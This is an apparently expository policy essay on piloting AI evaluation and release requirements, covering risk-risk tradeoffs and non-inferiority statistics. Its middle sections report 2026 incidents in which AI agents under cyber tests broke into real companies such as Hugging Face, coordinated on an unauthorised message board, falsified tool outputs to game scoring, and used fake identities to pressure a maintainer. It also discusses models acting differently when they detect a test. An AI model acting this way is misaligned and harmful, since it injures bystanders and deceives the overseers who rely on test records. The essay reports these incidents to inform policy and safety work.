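# Staged pilots and phased rollout of AI evaluation and release requirements

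## What a pilot of an AI rule is meant to prove

A government that wants to regulate advanced AI can try a rule on a few companies before imposing it on the rest. Suppose a regulator orders five AI developers to admit outside evaluators for a year. The evaluators read internal logs, interview staff and test the safeguards around unreleased models. The companies cooperate and no disaster occurs. At the end of the year, the regulator extends the requirement to every developer of comparable systems, arguing that the pilot has shown the rule to be safe.

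Such trials appeal to regulators who know too little to write a good rule but cannot wait until they know more. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, call this an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a policy that does not work, while delay may leave society open to serious harm. A pilot binds few companies for a short time while producing evidence. Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review of government pilots for the British Cabinet Office, advised ministers to weigh the cost of piloting against the greater risk of building preventable flaws into a policy. He also wanted them to count a pilot that exposes a flaw as a success. In the example, whether one quiet year at five companies justifies a rule for all of them depends on what the year tested.

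### The rule, the product and the procedure

A requirement obliges an AI developer to test a model, admit outside evaluators or meet conditions before release. Authorities have several ways to introduce a requirement gradually and several ways to approve a product gradually, and the names for these overlap.

| Arrangement | What happens | What is on trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Some developers live under a requirement for a limited time, to inform a decision about the rest | The requirement, or the procedure for carrying it out |
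| Phased rollout | An authority extends a requirement in steps, by developer, by duty or by date | Nothing, unless the authority can still change course |
| Staged approval | An authority permits one product or plant step by step, each step resting on evidence from the last | The product or plant |
| Regulatory sandbox | A company tries out a new product under supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed | The product |

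A pilot differs from the first step of a phased rollout only if its results can still change the decision. Jowell's panel found that British departments used "pilot" for programmes whose content and delivery ministers had already fixed, and "pathfinder" or "trailblazer" for genuine trials. One minister recalled being given a list of such labels to choose from. PIRU, a British policy research unit, later summarised the panel's review as finding that many of the pilots were not strictly pilots, because nobody evaluated them or because ministers decided before the evaluators reported.

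A pilot can also become a rollout before it has finished. The Scottish Executive piloted drug treatment and testing orders in Glasgow and Fife. These sentences require offenders to undergo treatment and regular drug tests. In September 2001 it began a phased national rollout based on interim findings. According to Jowell, the earlier rollout in England and Wales and pressure in the Scottish Parliament influenced the timing, and some judges had little experience of the orders when the evaluation took place. Similarly, if the regulator would have kept the duty unchanged even after a bad year with the five AI developers, that year was the early start of a rollout it had already decided on.

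Staged approval applies to a particular thing that somebody has built or wants to build. Nuclear regulators approve power plants this way, using hold points that the operator may not pass until the regulator agrees. AI proposals sometimes combine staged approval with phased rollout. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which companies at first only notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and might eventually need a regulator's permission. Tightening these duties over the years is a phased rollout. Permitting a particular run because the developer has made a structured case that it is acceptably safe is approval of a product. A hundred well-judged permissions would be evidence about those training runs, but would not show whether the permission system had made the industry safer. Developers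 might, for instance, have moved risky work into runs too small to need permission.

Sandboxes are the easiest of these to confuse with pilots, because European law has made them familiar in AI. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework in which an authority lets a provider develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under supervision, according to the text reproduced by FARI, a Brussels research institute. This period comes before the system goes on the market, according to the Act's text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The draft implementing rules also require authorities to agree on a plan with each participant that covers objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

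Sandboxes in general may loosen some rules while they run, as the European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023) notes, whereas a pilot of a requirement adds a duty. A regulator may well learn something about its rules from a sandbox, but a good result mainly shows how one product did under lighter rules. The measures of success differ too. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology, neither of which measures harm.

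### Who would be covered

The requirements apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under California's SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The count is approximate and specific to California's thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues still list the choice of companies among the design decisions the state has to make. If five companies join the pilot, as in the opening example, then by this estimate at most three others remain under the same thresholds. To extend the duty much further, a regulator would have to lower the thresholds and include developers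 smaller than any in the pilot.

### Feasibility, benefit and added risk

The regulator in the example might want to learn whether the requirement is feasible, meaning that evaluators can get clearance, see what they need and finish in time at a bearable cost. It might want to learn whether the requirement brings a benefit by making accidents rarer or milder than they would otherwise have been. Or it might want assurance that the requirement adds no risk. Statisticians use the term *non-inferiority* when a new arrangement is shown to be no worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The margin is the largest increase in risk that the regulator would accept, and the regulator has to set it before seeing the data.

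A pilot needs separate evidence of a rule's benefits and its added risks, because a rule can reduce one risk while creating another. Evaluators who find gaps in a company's monitoring reduce one danger, but they also learn about the company's systems, and that knowledge could leak. Counting the gaps they find doesn't measure the risk of a leak.

Jowell's review separates *process pilots*, which explore how to put a policy into practice, from *impact pilots*, which measure its effects against a comparison group that has not received it. He asks officials to say in advance which kind they are running, because the choice determines the methods and timetable. Medical researchers use "pilot" more narrowly. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, guidance from a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, says that a pilot answers the question "Can I do this?" and leaves "Does this work?" to a full trial.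 It lists assessing safety as a common misuse of pilots. Small samples will reveal a death or a run of serious injuries, but they will probably miss anything rarer, so finding no safety concerns in a pilot does not show that the treatment is safe.

*Probiotic Human Study Design and Reporting (PRODARE)* (2026) calls the mistake a common misconception. A veterinary journal had to correct one case in print. It had published a "pilot study" of an immune treatment for sarcoids, a kind of skin tumour, in horses. The study's stated objectives included tolerability and response rate. DiBartola and Hinchcliff (2022), in *Response from Co‐Editor‐in‐Chiefs*, conceded that a pilot cannot achieve such aims and that the authors should not have used the word.

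British and medical usage differ on whether a pilot should measure effects. Jowell's impact pilots do, and NCCIH says a pilot should not, but most of the disagreement is about size. A trial of a welfare policy on thousands of people, with thousands more for comparison, can produce a usable estimate of the policy's effect, even if it is called a pilot. A trial on five AI developers is closer to the small clinical study, so NCCIH's warning applies to it in full.

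Recent writing on AI pilots is mostly careful about what they prove, though its wording can invite a looser reading. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) judge from short pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI that reviews by embedded evaluators are "feasible and valuable", while noting that the pilots were narrow in scope. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. "Feasible" is well supported because the reviews took place. "Valuable" rests in good part on weaknesses that the evaluators found in Anthropic's monitoring, which is evidence of benefit. Calling the reviews feasible and valuable does not mean that total risk stayed level, though a legislator might read it that way.

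A more formal design comes from Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that independent auditors question a developer's staff, without AI help, about research and code that AI systems largely produced, to see whether some responsible human understands it. Their pilot would take two auditors about three months at one company, roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's. They would register the criteria of success beforehand:

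- two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90 percent of the time;
- preparation stays within the allotted hours 90 percent of the time;
- at least 90 percent of meetings take place within the agreed period.

All of these thresholds concern feasibility and reliability. The pilot would also record how often auditors find gaps in understanding, but Bodkin and colleagues concede that finding none could mean either that staff are well informed or that the audit fails to detect ignorance. The pilot's results could not show which explanation was correct. The pilot could therefore meet every threshold and leave the effect on risk unknown. Bodkin and colleagues still envisage wider use after a successful pilot and, with more experience, a legal mandate. Justifying the mandate would require more than meeting those thresholds.

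Political pressure pushes in the same direction. Ettelt (2014), in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, found that policy-makers typically want robust, defensible proofs of success from a pilot and are uncomfortable with the damaging conclusions a rigorous evaluation can produce. A small pilot's good results are usually about feasibility, but a minister can announce that "the pilot succeeded" without specifying what it succeeded at.

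### From the pilot to the industry

The regulator's reasoning in the opening example, written out, has four premises:

1. The pilot developers complied with the requirement.
2. Risk among them did not rise.
3. The other developers resemble them in what matters.
4. Extending the requirement changes nothing else that matters.

Therefore the requirement will not raise risk across the industry.

If all four hold, the conclusion is reasonable. They need different kinds of evidence, and a pilot provides much more for some than for others.

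The regulator can check compliance from records of which systems the evaluators asked to see, which requests the company refused and how long the answers took. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give the evaluator its reasons whenever it denies a request, and a file of such refusals would show whether the evaluators had real access or were merely on site. The standard for compliance should be set before the pilot year begins, because otherwise almost any level of cooperation can pass for compliance afterwards. NCCIH gives the example of a clinical pilot that counts as workable if at least 70 percent of participants in each group attend eight of twelve sessions.

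Judging whether risk rose requires estimating what would have happened without the requirement. British evaluators of the Education Maintenance Allowance, a payment to keep teenagers in education, compared the pilot districts with matched districts that did not have it. Frontier AI has at most a handful of companies to compare, and all of them replace their models during the year, so a change in the number of incidents may come from a more capable model rather than the requirement.

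Small numbers make this worse. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, point out that a small sample will often contain no adverse events even where such events are relatively common. Suppose a pilot observes five developers for one year, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious accident in that time. The chance that none of them has an accident is about 95 percent. If the requirement doubles each developer's risk to 2 percent, that chance is still about 90 percent. The regulator would very likely see a year without accidents whether or not the rule had doubled the risk. Evidence for the second premise therefore has to come largely from precursors, which are lesser events, such as near misses, that happen more often than the accident they may foreshadow. Somebody also has to show that those precursors do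 track the accident.

Showing that other developers resemble those in the pilot requires facts about companies outside it, namely their security, safety staff, internal use of AI and willingness to cooperate. Researchers call the degree to which a result holds for people, firms, times or conditions outside the study its *external validity*. Jowell warns against assuming that what works for one subgroup will work in the same way for others, and the Scottish Executive ran its own pilot of drug treatment orders although the Home Office had already tested them in England and Wales. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the companies closest to the state of the art should be the first to try its most demanding forms of audit, because their systems will be the first to pose the greatest risks. This directs scrutiny to the most dangerous systems, but it also means the pilot companies are chosen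 for a trait that other developers lack.

The last premise is that extending the rule changes nothing else. A pilot cannot test this because the rule is not yet running at full scale. One constraint at that scale is the supply of evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified for embedded work, and that these may have to take staff away from research and pre-release testing. Under the staffing that Bodkin and colleagues propose, continuous audits of eight developers would need sixteen full-time specialists for those audits alone. The first five developers might get the best evaluators available and the next few might get novices, or testing elsewhere might lose staff to supply them.

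The stakes can change with the scale. The comprehension-audit pilot would carry no binding commitment to restrict development, but under the full scheme a failed audit halts the affected work until staff fix the failure. An engineer who admits confusion to an auditor risks little during the pilot but could hold up a release under the full scheme. To test the fourth premise, the regulator would need a count of qualified evaluators, an estimate of what work they would stop doing, and some trial of the requirement with its penalties in force.

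## How an evaluation or release requirement could raise risk

A duty to test AI models can raise risk as well as lower it, so the regulator needs evidence for its second premise, that risk among the pilot developers did not rise. Testing a model involves some risky steps. Engineers run it with safeguards switched off, outsiders gain access to it, and its release has to wait. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models undergoing security tests broke into the systems of companies unconnected to the tests.

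A measure that reduces one danger can create or worsen others. *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book on health and environmental policy by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, calls this a *risk-risk tradeoff*. The danger the measure is meant to reduce is the *target risk*, and those it creates or worsens are *countervailing risks*, which may differ in kind or fall on other people. The net effect is the fall in the target risk minus the rise in the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing before release cuts the chance of a serious accident with a new model from 4 percent to 2 percent, but the tests themselves carry a 0.5 percent chance of an equally serious accident. Testing then lowers total risk by about 1.5 percentage points. If the developer would have run the same tests anyway, a legal duty to run them changes neither risk.

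### Tests that reached real systems

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can attack computer systems. The tester typically places an *agent*, a model that works through many steps on its own, in a simulated network and asks it to find hidden data. To measure the model's full ability, testers switch off filters that block dangerous requests from the public. This can make the agent under test far more dangerous than the product. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under the production ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

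In the gravest case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during an internal cyber evaluation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI's fuller August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the intrusion to the days after 10 July. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents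 in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board, and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs and identifies three incidents in six of them, the earliest in April. All involved test environments from Irregular, a security firm that several developers use. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. The consequences differed:

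- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company whose credentials it then obtained.
- An internal research model compromised an application at a third organisation, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

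Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Other developers had used Irregular's tests too. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had exploited a real website in one of them. Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August, according to a letter to the company from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Meta's model had breached an unidentified company and altered its internal environment. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had published the story. Google argued that it did not need to announce the matter because the model had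 stopped before doing further damage and its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, in which a fictional company's name matched a real web domain. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. On either account, one supplier's faults reached four developers. A requirement that sent every developer to the same few approved evaluators could spread a fault in the same way.

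The incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

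There is no evidence that a legal duty prompted any of these tests. OpenAI's July evaluation was internal, Irregular worked for developers as customers, and AISI describes itself as a trusted testing partner. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government's own cyber tests, which the White House had finalised by early August, are voluntary. The incidents show that testing can harm bystanders, but not whether a requirement would lead to more harm. That depends on how many extra tests the requirement causes and how well people run them.

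Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a rule that led to 100,000 more runs of the same kind would produce about four more such cases. This estimate is very rough, since four of the six runs hit the same organisation and repairing one scenario could prevent most repeats. At AISI, where agents had internet access by design, the share was one run in twelve. The models and tasks also differed, but how testers set up the environment probably matters more than how many tests they run.

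Releasing a model without knowing what it can do is also dangerous. A model that can break into a company's systems during a test might do the same for a criminal who pays for access. OpenAI uses these evaluations to choose safeguards for deployment, and AISI tests models to find dangerous behaviour before the public has access to them.

A short pilot can end before anyone discovers the incidents that happened during it. Anthropic found its April incident on 24 July, and Google's tests in May became public in September. A pilot that ran from April to June 2026 could have ended with no recorded incidents, even though models had already broken into several companies.

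### Would better containment be enough?

These cases arguably call for better containment of tests rather than fewer tests. Containment looks like what Graham and Wiener call a *risk-superior move*, a change that lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk. Anthropic believes it could have prevented its incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every connection before the tests began, watching the logs in real time and telling the models which systems were off limits. AISI will now require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

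Better-designed tasks would also help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI concluded that persistence on seemingly impossible tasks had contributed to the attack. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts so that the task appeared to have no legitimate solution, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

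The reply applies less well to OpenAI's case. Irregular's environments had an open connection that nobody had noticed, whereas OpenAI had closed off direct internet access and its models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Security staff opened an incident on 5 July and rebuilt the affected service, but by 8 July agents were online again. Testers have to build the containment before they know how capable the model is, because the test is meant to find that out. Irregular itself expects that existing safeguards may not hold as models become stronger, even if testers apply them better.

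Containment can also make a test less informative, because a sealed test might miss an ability that the model would show after release. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the danger. Monitoring is also difficult because the logs of a cyber evaluation are full of attacks that the tester asked for. Irregular estimates that its incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. A requirement with a tight deadline would keep testers under that time pressure.

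It is also unclear whether evaluators have found the right causes. Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected clients beyond those already known, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In a later article, The Record quoted a critic, Woodward, who found three incompatible explanations in Irregular's account of the matching domain name: an oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is designed. One proposed remedy, checking the environment again before each run, would directly address only the last.

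Cutting back on tests would be a poor answer, as the reply argues, because developers would go on training and using the same models while knowing less about them. But the reply does not show that a requirement to test is harmless. A rule that prescribes tests and leaves containment to each developer could increase the number of hazardous test runs. A rule that also sets conditions for containment and requires evaluators to report faults to every affected client might make even the tests that developers already run safer than they were in 2026. A pilot would have to include those conditions, because containment is the part most likely to fail.

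### More people with access, more findings to leak

An outside evaluation gives more people access to an unreleased model, and sometimes to a version without its safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover latent risks. Access to the internals is also more useful to a thief than being able to send the model questions. Each additional account or site gives a thief another way in, and an evaluator may have weaker security than the developer.

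Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026) reported two incidents of its own. In March, somebody stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's staff failed to notice partly because they were used to seeing strange errors during large evaluations. In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's systems. During the same period, a flaw in one of its public services made some sensitive model outputs accessible in principle, though METR believes the attackers did not get them. Nobody stole an unreleased model in either incident, and METR treats both as near misses, which makes them precursors in the sense used here.

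Evaluation findings can also be dangerous, because a record of how a model broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. In AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public view, so material from one test reached another without any human passing it on.

These risks have to be weighed against the weaknesses that outsiders find and help to close. Charnock and colleagues' evaluators found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, and OpenAI reported to the vendor the software flaws that its models had discovered. An evaluator who works on the developer's premises and machines adds a person with access but no new site for thieves to attack. Whether outside access raises or lowers the risk of theft depends largely on how the evaluator's security compares with the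 developer's. A regulator could compare the two before a pilot begins.

*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in external evaluation, argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' confidential information especially poorly. A developer that learned the content of a test in advance could train its model to pass, and the regulator would then learn little from the good result.

### False assurance

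A passed test can raise risk if it leads a developer to release a dangerous model or monitor it less closely. The test may have missed the dangerous ability. The model may also have behaved differently because it detected the test. Researchers call this detection *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass even if it behaved badly with users.

In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for simulated ones. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 recognised the same thing in all four of its runs and carried on. The three incidents were not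 a controlled comparison, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from them, but they suggest that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. A test may therefore overstate the danger from models that act more recklessly when they think nothing is real, and understate the danger from models that behave better when they think they are being tested. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions were real.

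The July agents also reasoned about how the test would grade them. According to Greenblatt, their most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick or tamper with it. More than 7 percent of the transcripts in the investigators' dataset contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found no successful change to the underlying record, and all the falsifications they saw were easy to notice. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Even so, a regulator who relies on test records needs to know that the model under test cannot alter them.

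The more people rely on a pass, the greater the danger of false assurance. That danger is greater under a rule that treats a pass as permission to release than under one that requires the developer to report the results and keep monitoring the model after release. An imperfect test can still lower risk if it stops some dangerous releases, and without any test a regulator has to rely on what the developer says.

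### Staff, delay and displaced work

Compliance takes time from people who could be doing other safety work. OpenAI's July incident shows how much those people can matter. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how significant this was. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. There is no evidence that compliance work caused this lapse, but a rule that kept the same people busy with paperwork would make a similar one more likely. Under a general rule, a shortage of outside evaluators could make the problem worse. A better-designed rule might instead make such lapses less likely by requiring staff to follow up every unexplained breach of a test environment,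 or by giving managers a reason to hire more safety staff.

Delaying a model's release can raise risk when that model is safer than the one in use. Of the three Anthropic models, only the most recent stopped once it recognised a real target. If newer models tend to behave better, holding one back for three months leaves users with a less cautious model for that time. A delay may also hurt defenders, because the skills that help an attacker find weaknesses also help a security team repair them. After the attack, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to its cyber capabilities. Hugging Face had begun its own investigation with open-source models, so a delay would not necessarily leave defenders helpless. A rule could also give vetted defenders early access.

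The case for delaying release is that nobody knows the new model is safer until it has been tested. But if release depends on the tests, a fault in them can disrupt releases. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. If a law had required a completed cyber evaluation before release, the halt could have stopped the company's releases too and put pressure on staff to restart the tests before fixing them.

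A release requirement might also lead developers to keep models for internal use, where the requirement does not apply, if it makes release slow and expensive. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, so a rule triggered only by release would not have covered it. No one has shown that OpenAI kept the model internal to avoid a rule, but the case demonstrates that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. Duties that begin with training or internal use would cover such models, but they would also bring more testing and more outside access, with the risks already described.

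Customers who dislike the delay could also take their work to a smaller or foreign developer that the rule does not cover and whose models face fewer checks. Graham and Wiener call it a *risk transfer* when a measure shifts the same risk from one group to another. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach capabilities comparable to those of its July agents, which would make switching easier. The requirement could still lower total risk if the most capable models remained with the developers it covers. The regulator would have to monitor companies outside the pilot to find out.

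Much of the harm from these mechanisms would fall on people outside the five pilot companies, so a regulator who counted accidents only at those companies would miss it.

| Mechanism | What a pilot could observe | How soon | Where the harm would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test causes harm | Actions outside the permitted systems, if someone reviews every run | Within hours with live monitoring; about three months in Anthropic's earliest case | Mostly on third parties, such as Hugging Face |
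| More people and sites have access to the model | Stolen credentials, attempted intrusions, gaps in evaluators' security | Days to weeks for attempts; a successful theft may stay hidden | On the pilot developer first, then on victims of misuse |
| Dangerous findings leak | Exposed files and unauthorised access to them | Weeks for the exposure; misuse may follow after the pilot | Mostly elsewhere, on users of the vulnerable systems |
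| A passed test gives false assurance | Signs that a model recognised the test, altered records, different behaviour after release | During the test for altered records; months after release for the rest | On users and the public |
| Safety staff move to compliance | Hours spent, postponed safety work, alerts nobody followed up | Within months | On the pilot developer first, then possibly on others |
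| A safer model or defensive tool arrives late | Days added to each release and the defenders left waiting | At once for the delay; the attacks it let through are hard to identify | Mostly elsewhere, on users and defenders |
| Work stays internal | Use of unreleased models, if the regulator can see internal records | Within months | On the developer and on third parties |
| Work moves to developers outside the rule | Little, unless the regulator also collects data from those developers | Possibly years | Elsewhere |

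## What it takes to show that risk has not risen

Even if the regulator could count every incident that the requirement caused, including those at companies outside the pilot, the total after one year at five developers would be very small. Many different levels of risk could produce such a small total. To say more than "nothing went wrong", the regulator needs to decide how large an increase in risk would matter and then work out whether the pilot could have revealed it.

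### Finding no increase and ruling one out

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the requirement made no difference. The regulator rejects that assumption only if the pilot produces more incidents than chance would easily explain. A small pilot rarely produces that many even if the requirement increases risk, so the regulator will most likely find no increase either way.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The regulator assumes that the requirement has raised risk by at least the margin, and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it. The usual measure is the *risk ratio*, the incident rate with the requirement divided by the rate without it. If the margin is 1.5, the regulator will tolerate a rise of less than 50 percent, and the requirement passes if the *upper confidence limit* of the risk ratio is below 1.5. At a 95 percent confidence level,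 if the true ratio were above this limit, a result as low as the observed one would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

The two tests can give opposite impressions of the same pilot. An estimated ratio of 0.8 with an upper limit of 2.5 looks like an improvement, but it fails against a margin of 1.5 because the risk may have more than doubled. An estimate of 1.1 with an upper limit of 1.3 looks slightly worse but passes because the upper limit is below the margin.

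Showing that a requirement has not raised risk takes less data if the requirement lowers risk than if it leaves risk unchanged. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower, an 80 percent chance of showing any improvement with 95 percent confidence would take about 11 billion miles. They noted that a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the cars are not worse by more than a set margin, could need fewer miles if people would accept slightly worse cars but expected better ones. With a margin of 10 percent, their formula gives about 5 billion miles if the death rate is 20 percent lower, and about 57 billion if it is the same as for human drivers.

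"No worse" also has to refer to a particular harm. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) call the demand that a new computer not worsen risk "often ambiguous". Their example is an alarm system, which can fail by missing an emergency or by raising a false alarm. If a replacement does better on one and worse on the other, whether it is safer depends on how its operators respond. An evaluation requirement can also lower one risk and raise another, so the regulator would have to weigh the two against each other before the pilot or give each its own margin.

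### Who should set the margin

For severe harms, it helps to state the margin as an absolute number and calculate the total risk it allows, because a 50 percent rise in the chance of a catastrophe could kill many people, while the same rise in the number of leaked test questions is a nuisance. Littlewood and Strigini do this for aircraft. Even if a critical system fails catastrophically only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Similarly, a margin of one extra catastrophe per 1,000 developer-years, applied to eight developers over ten years, allows about an 8 percent chance of at least one catastrophe caused by the requirement.

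Statisticians can do this arithmetic, but they have no special authority to decide whether 8 percent is acceptable. Developers and evaluators both have money at stake, and much of the harm would fall on people who work for neither. That is a good reason for a legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, to set the margin, publish it and invite objections before the pilot begins.

The public could help decide more than the margin. Mayo (1985) observed that debates about public participation in regulating hazards assume that the public's interest lies in policy values, not in technical questions. She proposed involving people in the statistical questions too. The public has a stake in the choice of confidence level, for example, because it determines which mistakes are more likely. A strict test protects people from a harmful rule, but it also rejects more useful ones. Kalra and Paddock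 make this point about driverless cars. If tests fail to show that a safer car is safer, people go on dying in crashes that it would have prevented. Continuing without an AI requirement is also a choice about risk, and the same few developer-years of data cannot show that it is safe.

It would be a mistake to choose the margin based on how much data the pilot can produce. With five companies and one year, a margin wide enough to test is far too wide when the risk is a catastrophe.

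### What a quiet pilot rules out

The calculation is simplest when no incident occurs. Suppose each evaluation has the same chance *p* of causing an incident, and the evaluations are independent. The chance that *n* evaluations all pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest value of *p* that the quiet pilot leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent and solve:

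(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Doctors know this as the *rule of three*, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a disastrous complication.

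If a hypothetical pilot ran 40 evaluations without an incident, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 7.2 percent per evaluation, and the approximation would give 7.5 percent. For rates over time, the approximate upper limit is three divided by the number of developer-years. Five developer-years without an incident are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.6 incidents per developer per year, or three incidents a year across five companies. To lower the limit to one incident per 1,000 developer-years, the regulator would need about 3,000 developer-years without an incident, which would take 375 years with eight companies.

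Accepting less confidence does not help much. Kalra and Paddock report that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the regulator would still need almost 700 developer-years without an incident to support a limit of one in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly at that limit, the regulator would have an even chance of seeing no incidents over that period.

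Engineers testing driverless cars have faced the same problem with much more data. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, but it still publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one.

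Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of about that severity had prompted their work. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while stating that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

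Fixing bugs as they appear makes software more reliable, but showing that it is reliable enough can still take a very long time. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of improving reliability to one experimental program and extrapolated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach an acceptable failure rate. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often turn up first, so each later one takes longer to find.

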